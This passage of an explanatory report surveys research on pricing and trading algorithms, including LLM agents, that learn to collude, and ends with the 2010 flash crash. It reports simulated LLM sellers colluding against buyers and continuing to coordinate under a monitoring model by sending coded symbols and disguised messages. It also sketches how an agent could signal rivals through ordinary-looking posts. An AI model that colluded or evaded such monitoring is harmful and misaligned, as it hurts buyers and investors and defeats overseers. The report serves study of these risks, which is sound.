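The net loss also depends heavily on one project. Aiccelerate DAO had only about 1% of the accounts, but its holders lost an average of $16,614 each, or roughly $166 million altogether, which is 86% of the total. Yu and colleagues' method can't distinguish a purchase from a free transfer, so an insider who received free tokens at the peak would appear to have paid full price and then lost most of it. A few such accounts could have inflated the total considerably.

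The pattern of early winners and late losers resembles a pump-and-dump but isn't evidence of one. Yu and colleagues attribute the rise in prices to excitement about AI rather than to coordination in messaging groups, and they don't accuse the projects of deliberately causing losses. Prices had little connection with the agents' trading. One project, Vader AI, had tokens worth $143 million at their peak, but its fund never held more than about $27,000. At nearly every project, the token's price peaked before the fund's size did, so the price can't have been a response to a growing fund.

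The same gap appears with Truth Terminal, an AI program that posts publicly and gives investment advice. Its money came partly from GOAT, a memecoin (a token whose price depends mainly on jokes and attention), and partly from an investment by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Holders as a group were $24.1 million ahead in February 2026, although more than half of them had lost money. Truth Terminal's own fund had made a loss, so its trading can't explain the holders' gains.

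The program's posts may have attracted buyers, but so may news of a famous investor's support and promotion by people who already owned the token. To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare when each post appeared with the trades that followed, and to know whether a person had chosen or approved the post. Yu and colleagues measured who gained and lost, which can't show whether the program, its owners or its fans moved the price.

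## How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

In tacit collusion, rivals keep their prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Unlike a pump-and-dump, it doesn't depend on persuading anyone. Most research on whether algorithms collude this way concerns sellers of ordinary goods, not traders in securities.

### Why a seller might not undercut

Many of the experiments use the same imaginary market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and in each period both choose a price at the same time. The cheaper seller gets more customers, though not all of them. In the competitive outcome, both charge 1.47 and earn 22.3 each per period, and neither can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.925 for each product, and each seller would then earn 33.75.

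The higher price gives each seller a reason to undercut the other. If one cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.925, it sells 62 units instead of 36 and earns 41.2, so the high price would not hold in a market that lasted only one period.

In a repeated market, the other seller can respond. Suppose both follow a simple rule: charge 1.925 until somebody undercuts, then charge 1.47 forever. Undercutting brings an extra 7.4 once and costs 11.5 in every later period. Whether it pays depends on patience, which economists measure with the discount factor δ (delta), the value today of one unit of profit next period. High prices hold if:

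π_monopoly / (1 − δ) ≥ π_undercut + δ × π_competitive / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of earning the monopoly profit forever. The right side is the value of undercutting once and earning the competitive profit afterwards. Rearranging gives:

δ ≥ (π_undercut − π_monopoly) / (π_undercut − π_competitive) = (41.2 − 33.75) / (41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39

A seller that values next period's profit at 39% or more of today's therefore does better by keeping its price high. Even if the punishment lasts only one period at 1.47 before both sellers return to 1.925, keeping the price high is still more profitable than undercutting as long as δ is above about 0.65.

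Fast software makes the condition easier to meet. If rivals notice a price cut and respond within an hour, the next period is only an hour away, and hardly any firm values profit less because it arrives an hour later.

But the condition shows only that high prices can last. Charging 1.47 forever is equally stable for two sellers, and people who want to move from that low price to the high one would normally have to talk to each other. It isn't obvious that two programs could make that move without talking.

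### Learning from a table

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari et al., 2020) tested this with Q-learning, which learns by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table of how much each action is worth in each situation. Here the action is a price, and the situation is the pair of prices the two sellers charged last period. With 15 allowed prices, the table covers 225 situations and has 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of all future profit, discounted by δ, from charging that price in that situation.

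After each period, the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the new situation)

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far one result moves the estimate. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.925, and the cell for cutting to 1.66 holds 650. The program tries the cut and earns 41.2, but the best cell in the resulting situation holds only 560 because the rival tends to respond with low prices. The new value is 0.85 × 650 + 0.15 × (41.2 + 0.95 × 560), or about 638, so undercutting now looks slightly worse. After many such corrections, the table reflects the profit lost to punishment, although nobody gave the program any information about punishment.

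Each program receives last period's prices and its own profit. It has no information about how customers respond to prices, and it can't send messages. To find out which prices are profitable, it sometimes picks one at random. In the main experiment, it did this in nearly every period at first and in about 2% of periods after a million periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of programs, generally until neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods.

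They measured the outcome with a profit index:

(π − π_competitive) / (π_monopoly − π_competitive)

The index is 0% if the programs earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. It ended up between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimenting, and at about 85% in the main experiment. With three sellers it was 64%, and with four it was 56%. In older laboratory experiments, people often colluded tacitly when there were two sellers but rarely when there were three.

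### Punished, then forgiven

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of pricing programs that had finished learning and forced one program to undercut the other for a single period before returning to its own strategy. In the next period, the other program cut its price sharply. Both prices then rose gradually and usually returned to normal after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that undercut made less profit than if it had left its price alone.

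Programs that experiment with prices will eventually undercut each other by accident. If they punish undercutting only temporarily, they can return to high prices afterward instead of getting stuck at low ones.

When the forced cut was small, both programs cut their prices further before raising them, which wouldn't happen if prices simply drifted back to their usual level after a disturbance. Calvano and colleagues also tried conditions in which punishment can't work. When δ was 0.35, below the threshold of about 0.4, the index fell to 16%. Programs that couldn't remember past prices earned little more than the competitive profit. These two results are strong evidence that the high prices depended on punishment.

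The programs don't behave quite like a sensible cartel, though. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026) cites later work showing that standard Q-learning punishes price rises as well as cuts, whereas a firm that wanted high prices would welcome a rise. Banerjee's own programs, which used neural networks, lowered their prices after a rival's cut and raised them after a rival's rise. This is weaker evidence of cartel-like behavior than it seems, because the programs could only choose moves relative to the rival's current price, such as matching it or going one step lower, and a program that always matched would show the same pattern.

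Banerjee also changed the market so that a seller that cut its price sharply kept some guaranteed customers for a while, which protected it from retaliation. Prices fell from 11.8% to 6.2% above the competitive level, as one would expect if the threat of punishment had been keeping them high.

### High prices without a strategy

Programs can also charge high prices because they have failed to learn how profitable undercutting is. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied "bandits", simple learning algorithms that track only the average payoff from each action. Two bandits repeatedly chose between a high price and a low one. Neither was given any information about the other's price or existence, so neither could have learned to punish the other for undercutting.

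Suppose two sellers each use a program to choose between a high price and a low one. Each seller earns 0.6 if both choose the high price and 0.3 if both choose the low one. If they choose differently, the cheaper seller earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The low price therefore earns more whatever the rival does. But two identical programs with no randomness always make the same choice, so the high price always earns each seller 0.6 and the low one 0.3, and both programs settle on the high price. Against a rival that chose either price at random with equal odds, the high price would earn 0.3 on average and the low one 0.65, so the program would learn to choose the low price.

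Douglas and colleagues proved that identical pricing programs that don't use randomness always end up preferring the high price. A broad class of programs that never stop experimenting at random end up competing, while programs that gradually stop may either compete or keep prices high. Prices can stay high even when the programs aren't exact copies. In 73,000 simulations of a common non-random method with different settings for each seller, 41% ended with high prices.

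Customers pay the same whether high prices come from strategy or from lockstep, but lockstep prices are less secure. A bandit algorithm doesn't deliberately punish a seller that undercuts it, so a firm could profit by finding a better strategy. Lockstep is also a realistic worry for AI agents, because isolated copies of one model have bought the same share at the same second.

This objection doesn't explain away the Q-learning result, because those programs did punish, and they competed when they had no memory. How a program learns still matters a great deal. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that programs typically reach competitive prices if, after every period, they also estimate what the prices they didn't choose would have earned. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs do learn genuine collusion when they experiment at random and learn only from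 the price they chose.

### Can they learn fast enough?

The pricing algorithms took 850,000 periods on average to learn when Calvano and colleagues used settings in the middle of the range they tried. That would be 97 years if prices changed every hour.

Calvano and colleagues give several reasons why the time needed for learning may be less of a problem than it seems. Profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and firms can train programs in simulations before using them, but this training carries over only partly. When trained programs were paired with new rivals, the profit index dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. They also note that periods are much shorter in financial markets, but caution that their model doesn't apply there as it stands.

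*Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) points out that earlier experiments usually gave both programs the same settings, such as the learning rate, which real rivals wouldn't coordinate on. When the settings differed, it was hard for all the programs to make more than the competitive profit at the same time. High prices returned with more elaborate programs that also modelled their rivals' behaviour.

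Frick (2026) addresses speed most directly in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replacing the Q-learning table with neural networks. A program that uses a table learns only about the price it tries, whereas a network also updates its estimates for similar prices. Frick's programs also experimented more in situations where their estimates were less certain. In 100 simulations of the same market, some pairs of programs reached self-sustaining high prices within 50,000 periods, or just under six years if prices are set hourly.

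Frick forced each program in each pair to undercut once, and reports that punishment made the cut unprofitable in 36% of these tests. That number alone is weak evidence of collusion, because at the competitive price no cut is profitable even without punishment. The figure was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. The average profit index was about 30%, below the 40% that programs choosing prices at random would have scored.

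The price paths are better evidence. In the pairs that passed the test, prices fell after the forced cut and then gradually recovered, as in the Q-learning experiment. Where undercutting did raise profit, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent, which a real firm might never notice.

Frick also tried a different learning method that pushed the index above 80% in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices change hourly. This was the quickest way to high prices, but the programs charged them whatever their rival did, so they were not following a collusive strategy. Frick shows that genuine collusion can emerge much faster than in the 2020 experiments, but not that it does so reliably.

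### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in real prices at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. There was no record of which stations used it, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that buy software may differ from the rest in other ways that affect profits, they used decisions by the brands' headquarters to isolate the effect of the software.

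In a working-paper version, Assad and the same co-authors found that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with a competitor. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. A margin is the gap between the selling price and the cost, so the percentage increase in the pump price is much smaller. If the margin were 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add just over 2 cents.

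Grondin and colleagues object that such studies can't separate collusion from better pricing, since a firm that adopts a learning program may also get a better model of its customers. But a better model should also raise margins at a station with no competitor, or one whose competitor hasn't adopted such a program. Margins didn't rise at either kind of station, so collusion is the more likely explanation.

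The prices don't show whether the programs were punishing each other or had just started changing prices together. According to Frick, margins took a couple of years to rise, and stations changed prices about once an hour. That gave the software roughly 17,500 periods, far fewer than Frick's own programs needed. The stations' software may have started with more knowledge than a program that learns from nothing, or people may have adjusted it.

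### Language models told to maximise profit

Language models have learned a great deal about business before they set their first price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Each agent received up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. The prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit, but no mention of collusion or of the competitor being a program.

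Fish and colleagues compared two prompts in 21 runs each. In one, they repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They were much higher with the profit-focused prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

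In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt. The average price was 1.79, well above the competitive price of 1.47. The language models' index values below are calculated from their average profits.

| Program | Source | Periods | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Calvano and colleagues | About a million | 85% |
| Neural networks | Frick | 50,000 | 30% |
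| GPT-4, prompt that mentions undercutting | Fish and colleagues | 300 | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, profit-focused prompt | Fish and colleagues | 300 | 43% |

Three hundred hourly prices take less than two weeks, so the objection about training time has little force against language models.

The effect of a prompt can be hard to predict. In theory, impatient sellers find it harder to keep prices high, so Fish and colleagues added an instruction that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it, and the agents given the instruction mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often. The instruction may have been too mild to matter, since a seller can prefer earlier profit and still have a δ far above 0.39.

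### What the models wrote about price wars

In the main experiment, the agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The profit-focused prompt produced about 60% of them.

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the sentences in an agent's plans affected its prices. They rewound the simulation to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The notes were deleted in both cases, so the deletion can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The plans therefore influence the price, but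 the effect is modest, and so few sentences mention price wars that they can explain only part of the outcome.

The agents also retaliated, though weakly. With the profit-focused prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 10% of any cut its competitor had made the period before. With the other prompt, the figure was about 2%. An agent that undercut from 1.925 to 1.66 for one period and then returned to 1.925 would gain 7.4 in profit and later lose only about 2.6, even under the stronger response, which fades over several periods. Fish and colleagues estimated these responses from ordinary price movements, and a sudden deep cut might provoke a harsher response. But if the estimates are right, the high prices depend more on the models' tendency to avoid starting a price war than on any real danger of one.

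When Fish and colleagues had agents with the two prompts compete, the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. Both agents still made more than the competitive profit. An owner therefore has some reason to choose the more aggressive wording, which would limit how high prices go. But owners may not realise they have this choice. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

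Prompt wording also affected bidding in auctions. Two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. When the prompt mentioned that lower bids mean higher profits for the winner, each agent's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value. When it instead mentioned that higher bids win more often, the agents bid almost the full value and their average profit was 0.6%.

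## Collusion among trading agents, with and without messages

Sellers collude by charging more, but most traders in a stock market choose only how much to buy or sell, and the price follows from everyone's orders. Traders with the same valuable information can collude by each trading less than they would in competition, so the price moves less and each share earns a larger profit. Market makers do quote prices, so they can collude much as sellers do, by keeping their spreads wide.

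### The missing odd eighths

Human market makers kept spreads wide on NASDAQ, a US stock market, in the early 1990s. Prices there moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar (12.5 cents). In a 1994 study of 100 heavily traded NASDAQ shares, William Christie and Paul Schultz found that for 70 of them, market makers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If every quote is a multiple of 25 cents, the spread can't be narrower than 25 cents. Any market maker could have attracted business by offering a spread of 12.5 cents, but hardly any did.

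Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, market makers in Amgen, Cisco, Intel and Microsoft began to use odd eighths, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. The cost of making a market doesn't halve overnight, so competition had probably not set the old spreads. Christie and Schultz had suggested that the market makers might be colluding without an explicit agreement. The US Department of Justice later found recordings of traders phoning to complain to firms that had broken the convention, so traders used messages for some of the punishment.

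Learning algorithms can keep spreads wide without communicating with each other. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo found that programs acting as market makers charged more than the competitive price, though the excess shrank as more of them competed. These programs had no memory of past prices, so they can't have been punishing one another.

### Earning more by trading less

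*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied informed traders instead of market makers. Suppose a share normally trades at $50, and two traders learn that its fundamental value is $51.20. Every thousand shares bought raises the price by one cent, and everyone pays the final price.

| | First trader buys | Second trader buys | Final price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
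|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40,000 | 40,000 | $50.80 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 30,000 | 30,000 | $50.60 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Only the first cheats | 45,000 | 30,000 | $50.75 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

If G is the gap between fundamental value and the normal price, λ is the price impact per share and there are I informed traders, the orders in the first two rows are:

competitive order = G / ((I + 1)λ)

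cartel order = G / (2Iλ)

Holding back raises each trader's profit by an eighth. It also makes the price less accurate, leaving it 60 cents below fundamental value instead of 40.

A trader in the cartel has the same reason to cheat as a seller who could undercut a rival. Two traders can sustain the cartel under the same condition as sellers in a repeated market, which is that they value next period's profit at least about 53% as much as today's. But that condition assumes each trader sees what the other did. Stock market orders are mostly anonymous, so a trader has to infer cheating from the price, which noise traders also move.

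### The simulated market

Dou and colleagues used Q-learning programs as the informed traders, the same kind of algorithm that Calvano and colleagues used for pricing. In each period, the programs trade a new asset that expires when the period ends, like an option on its last day. The programs receive the asset's exact fundamental value. Noise traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price.

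Another group of investors ignores news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. They could be pension funds hedging a risk or individuals who trade on chart patterns. If there are many of them, the market maker mostly passes the informed traders' orders on to them, and the price moves in proportion to those orders. If there are few, the market maker mainly tries to infer the asset's fundamental value from the orders it receives, as in Kyle's model.

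Each program's table covers the current fundamental value and the previous period's value and price. With 15 possible order sizes, that makes 46,500 cells. In the main experiments, Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of programs until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second, 50 billion would take almost 1,600 years, so firms would have to train such programs in simulated markets. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often do this. What the programs learn in training may carry over only partly, as happened with Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs.

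### Punishment triggered by a price

In theory, traders can sustain a cartel by watching for prices that move too far. In the example above, the price should end at $50.60 if both traders hold back, and cheating raises it to $50.75. If noise traders typically move the price by two cents, a 15-cent excess is a clear sign of cheating. The other trader can respond by competing hard for a few periods, which costs the cheater more than it gained. But if noise traders typically move the price by 50 cents, the same excess is almost no evidence of cheating.

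Dou and colleagues' programs learned something close to this strategy when many investors ignored news and there was very little noise trading. The programs earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make.

The researchers then added unexpected noise orders of different sizes that pushed the price too far. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual trade didn't change what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker one after that. A price threshold would produce this pattern, because the programs would respond to whether the price had crossed it, not how far. When the researchers forced one program to cheat, both programs traded aggressively in the next period and earned less than usual. Programs that couldn't use the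 previous price made no extra profit, which is strong evidence that punishment was keeping profits high.

The conditions were unusually favourable, though. By the model's formulas, a program's typical order in this market was about 100 units, while a typical noise order was 0.1. Punishment remained the main way to earn extra profit only while typical noise orders were below about three units. Few real markets are likely to have so little noise trading compared with informed trading.

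### A learning mistake that pays

With more noise, or with few investors who ignore news, the programs stopped punishing one another but often still made more than the competitive profit because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose that in the earlier example noise traders buy or sell 50,000 shares with equal odds, and that the other trader is holding back.

| Order | Profit if noise traders buy | Profit if noise traders sell | Average |
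|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 shares | $3,000 | $33,000 | $18,000 |
| 45,000 shares | −$2,250 | $42,750 | $20,250 |

The larger order is better on average, but its results vary more. A program that has bad luck with it the first few times gives it a low score and rarely tries it again, so the score stays too low. A program that has good luck gives it a high score and keeps using it until ordinary results bring the score down. Only scores that are too low tend to last, and this happens more often with large orders. All the programs therefore become too cautious, and each benefits from the others' caution.

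When Dou and colleagues forced one of these programs to trade more aggressively, it made more money at its rival's expense. The rival didn't respond, and the program went back to its cautious strategy in the next period. Changing how much the programs valued future profit hardly affected the results when noise was high, unlike when noise was low and collusion relied on punishment.

Neither route to collusion worked well at intermediate noise levels. The working paper reports that extra profits were lowest at these levels, while Goldstein, in his later summary of the research, says that collusion doesn't occur at them.

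*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so programs that never agreed to anything can't be colluding. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour, as traders making more than the competitive profit when any of them could gain briefly by cheating the others. The objection is stronger against collusion that comes from a learning mistake than against collusion sustained by the threat of punishment. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that Calvano and colleagues might not call the first kind collusion, and a program that nobody would punish for cheating holds back only because of its own error. Holding back affects other traders in much the same way whichever the cause.

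### Who pays

Both routes make prices less accurate and the market less liquid. The other traders' losses depend on who is in the market.

| Investors who ignore news | Noise trading | Main cause of extra profit | Profit of each program | Result for investors who ignore news | Result for noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Very low | Punishment | 54 | −108 | About 0 |
| Many | High | Learning mistake | 54 | −88 | −20 |
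| Many | Very high | Learning mistake | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few | Low | Learning mistake | 0.54 | About 0 | −1.08 |

Market makers roughly broke even in every case. Most of the investors' losses would have happened without collusion, because informed traders profit from less informed ones even when they compete. In the first row, each program would have earned about 49 by competing, so collusion accounts for only about a tenth of the 108 that the investors lost.

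Competition reduces the harm. As the number of programs rose towards nine, their extra profits generally fell and prices became more accurate. Dou and colleagues say that restricting the programs' memory could backfire, because it might prevent punishment but worsen the learning mistake.

### Programs that plan a bubble

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, describes programs that make money by trading too much together, rather than too little like the programs discussed so far. These programs are learning algorithms with a planning component that anticipates how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. The simulated market also contains trend-followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and traders who try to correct mispricing with limited means.

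When good news raises an asset's fundamental value, the planning programs buy heavily at the same time and push the price above that value. Trend-followers buy too, and the programs sell before the price returns to fundamental value. The programs can do the reverse after bad news. The result resembles a pump-and-dump, except that the rising price attracts buyers without anyone having to make a false claim. Goldstein says simpler programs, which only react to past results, don't behave this way.

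Creating a bubble is harder to coordinate than holding back. Once the price is far above fundamental value, each program has an incentive to sell before the others. If one program sells early and the bubble never grows, the others have little profit to withhold as punishment. Dou reports that the programs overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers, and converged on creating bubbles when trend-following was strong.

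Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because being in a laboratory doesn't itself change how an algorithm behaves. That is a good reason to trust what the experiments show about the programs, but the same programs could produce a different result in a real market with more noise, or with richer traders ready to bet against a bubble. Trading records can't easily show whether the results carry over because, as Goldstein points out, researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms.

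### Sellers that can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) also tested whether writing to one another helps trading agents collude. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded units of metal for 30 rounds. Each unit cost its seller $80 and was worth $100 to its buyer. Each agent could trade one unit per round, at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. In the main comparison, all the sellers used GPT-4.1. In half of the 20 sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the others. The prompt did not suggest using messages to collude.

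Agrawal and colleagues also tested two outside influences, oversight and pressure. In the oversight condition, the prompt warned sellers that they would lose their licences if caught colluding. Another model scored their messages and, after one flagrant message, limited everyone to five characters per message. In the pressure condition, the chief executive told sellers in a message that the company was tracking the average price of each seller's trades and would decommission sellers with poor margins.

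The last column of the table is an estimate, calculated by dividing total profit by the average profit per lot. At most 150 trades were possible.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate number of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
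| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could send messages planned to coordinate more often than those that couldn't. They also asked for higher prices, which became more alike over time. But their total profit was about a quarter lower, because their prices were too high for many trades to happen. A successful cartel would have made more money. The uncertainty ranges with and without messages overlap for both price and profit, so ten sessions per condition are too few to be confident about either difference.

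The benchmark is also weak. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between $80 and $100. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price in that range is equally competitive and would let everyone trade. A price of $96 could mean that sellers colluded or that they bargained hard. Aldridge notes that people in this type of auction make nearly all the worthwhile trades almost immediately, and that even programs bidding at random come close if they can't trade at a loss. The agents in Agrawal and colleagues' study made roughly half of the possible trades or fewer in every condition.

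Pressure had a much clearer effect than messages, though the sellers may just have been obeying an instruction to keep prices up. Oversight lowered prices, but had no visible effect when the chief executive also demanded high margins. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate. After the limit on message length, some sent a single symbol, such as a downward arrow, that could have told the others to lower their prices. One seller planned a message that would gauge the others' mood without seeming to fix prices.

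The choice of model made a smaller difference. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, which were more willing to compromise with buyers. The average trade price was $91.44 for GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 for Claude sellers and $89.37 for a mixed group, but these ranges overlap as well. The mixed group had the highest average profit, so mixing models didn't clearly protect buyers.

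### Would anyone punish a cheat?

High prices and profits alone can't show that agents are colluding. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested directly whether a rival would punish cheating. They copied a running market, including the agents' notes and all future random draws, then forced one agent in the copy to cheat for a single period. Any later difference in the rival's behaviour between the two markets came from the cheating or from some remaining randomness in the models' answers.

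They also showed how badly a measure based on outcomes can mislead. Their index is 0 if two informed traders compete and 1 if they trade as a cartel. Suppose each trader simply buys one share for every dollar by which the asset is undervalued, however deep the market is. The index is then:

4 × (1 − 1.41 / s)

Here s is the amount of noise trading relative to how much the asset's value varies. A higher s means each order moves the price less. The index is −1.7 when s is 1, which looks like strong competition, and 1.2 when s is 2, which looks like a cartel, even though the traders follow the same rule in both cases. One small model that Tran and Yu trained against copies of itself followed this rule. At s = 2, its profits were as high as a cartel's, but it never responded to cheating and traded the same way when it had no rival.

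Among language models that had prompts but no special training, GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level and showed no detectable response to cheating. In the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues used, only one of nine such models, GPT-5.2, punished a rival's price cut, and most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. GPT-5.2 matched a 10% cut in full one period later, whereas a seller maximizing only its current profit would match only 29–44% of it. Fish and colleagues estimated a response of 10% for GPT-4 from ordinary price movements. Even with GPT-5.2's stronger response, the cheater didn't clearly lose money, and only two of the eight GPT-5.2 sessions had cartel-like prices.

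Tran and Yu then trained a small model to set prices against different rivals. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high, because the rival would copy any cut. Against a rival that undercut, it learned to match the cuts. Two copies of either model earned about 96% of the extra profit available to a cartel. Copies of the first model never punished price cuts, so undercutting them was profitable. Copies of the second made a 20% cut unprofitable, but cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and only four of nine training runs produced agents that punished at all. A cartel that tolerates small cuts could gradually collapse as its members make one after another.

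Tran and Yu also found that Q-learning programs punished cheating in the pricing game but generally not in a trading market, where the learning mistake kept them cautious. When the market had very little noise, the programs responded weakly to cheating, and it was still profitable. This probably doesn't contradict Dou and colleagues, who found that punishment fails at any noise level when few investors ignore news. Tran and Yu's trading market has no such investors.

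If trading agents don't punish one another for deviating, their cartel-like profits are as fragile as the lockstep prices that Douglas and colleagues described. A changed prompt or a new trader with a different strategy could end those profits.

### Signalling in public

The sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' study could message each other privately. Public commentary also reaches rivals, and companies have been accused of using public announcements to coordinate. In 1992 the US Department of Justice sued eight large airlines and the company that collected and distributed their fares. The Department alleged that the airlines negotiated by announcing fare increases that would take effect on a future date. If rivals didn't match an increase, the airline could postpone or withdraw it before selling any tickets at the higher price. Airlines also allegedly used codes attached to fares to link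 routes, so that a rival that cut its price on one route would understand why it faced a cut on another. The airlines settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop announcing most fare changes in advance.

A trading agent could do something similar with a post. For example, a market maker's agent might write that a share's value is so uncertain that a 10-cent spread is reasonable, then widen its own spread and see whether others follow. If nobody does, it can narrow the spread again after losing a little business. The post proposes no deal and looks like ordinary analysis. Orders can also carry signals. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a seller may be inviting others to cooperate when it lowers its asking price by one cent while nothing else is happening.

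This would be harder for informed traders. A trader that announces it will buy slowly reveals that it thinks the share is cheap, which gives away the information it hopes to profit from. Rivals would also have good reason to doubt the promise, since in the earlier example a trader makes an extra $2,250 by persuading the other to hold back and then cheating. Traders usually can't connect a post to an anonymous order, whereas airlines could check one another's published fares. Market makers are more likely to use public signals, particularly in markets where their quotes carry their names.

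Nobody appears to have observed trading agents using public commentary to coordinate with rivals. Agrawal and colleagues studied private messages, and the learning algorithm in Byrd's experiment posted to influence a trader that read the feed, not to coordinate with a rival. Fayaz and colleagues' agents read one another's posts, but their simulated orders couldn't affect prices, so they had nothing to gain by jointly trading less aggressively. Researchers could use Tran and Yu's method to test for signalling by copying a market, removing one post from the copy, and comparing the spreads that rivals quote afterwards in each version. To find out whether the signal supported a cartel, they would also have to force one market maker to undercut the others and see whether the others punished it.

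## What past flash crashes and false headlines show

Trading programs reacted to one another long before any of them used a language model. On 6 May 2010, these reactions probably helped cause a flash crash, a steep fall in price that largely reverses within minutes or hours. US share indices fell 5–6% in about five minutes and soon recovered, although no economic news explained either move. In other episodes, a false headline set off the trading. Unlike the simulations, these events happened in real markets, but they are few and nobody can rerun them.

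### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US securities and futures markets, spent almost five months on their report on the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of the report's summary.

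Prices had been falling all day because of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the waiting offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would move the price further than it would have that morning.

At 2:32 the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using people and several programs that also factored in price and time.

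Many of the first contracts went to high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. The price fell 3% in those four minutes. To profit from the price gap, other firms bought the cheaper E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

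Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators' staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. Offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in those 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and within half an hour it had regained nearly all it had lost in the sudden fall.

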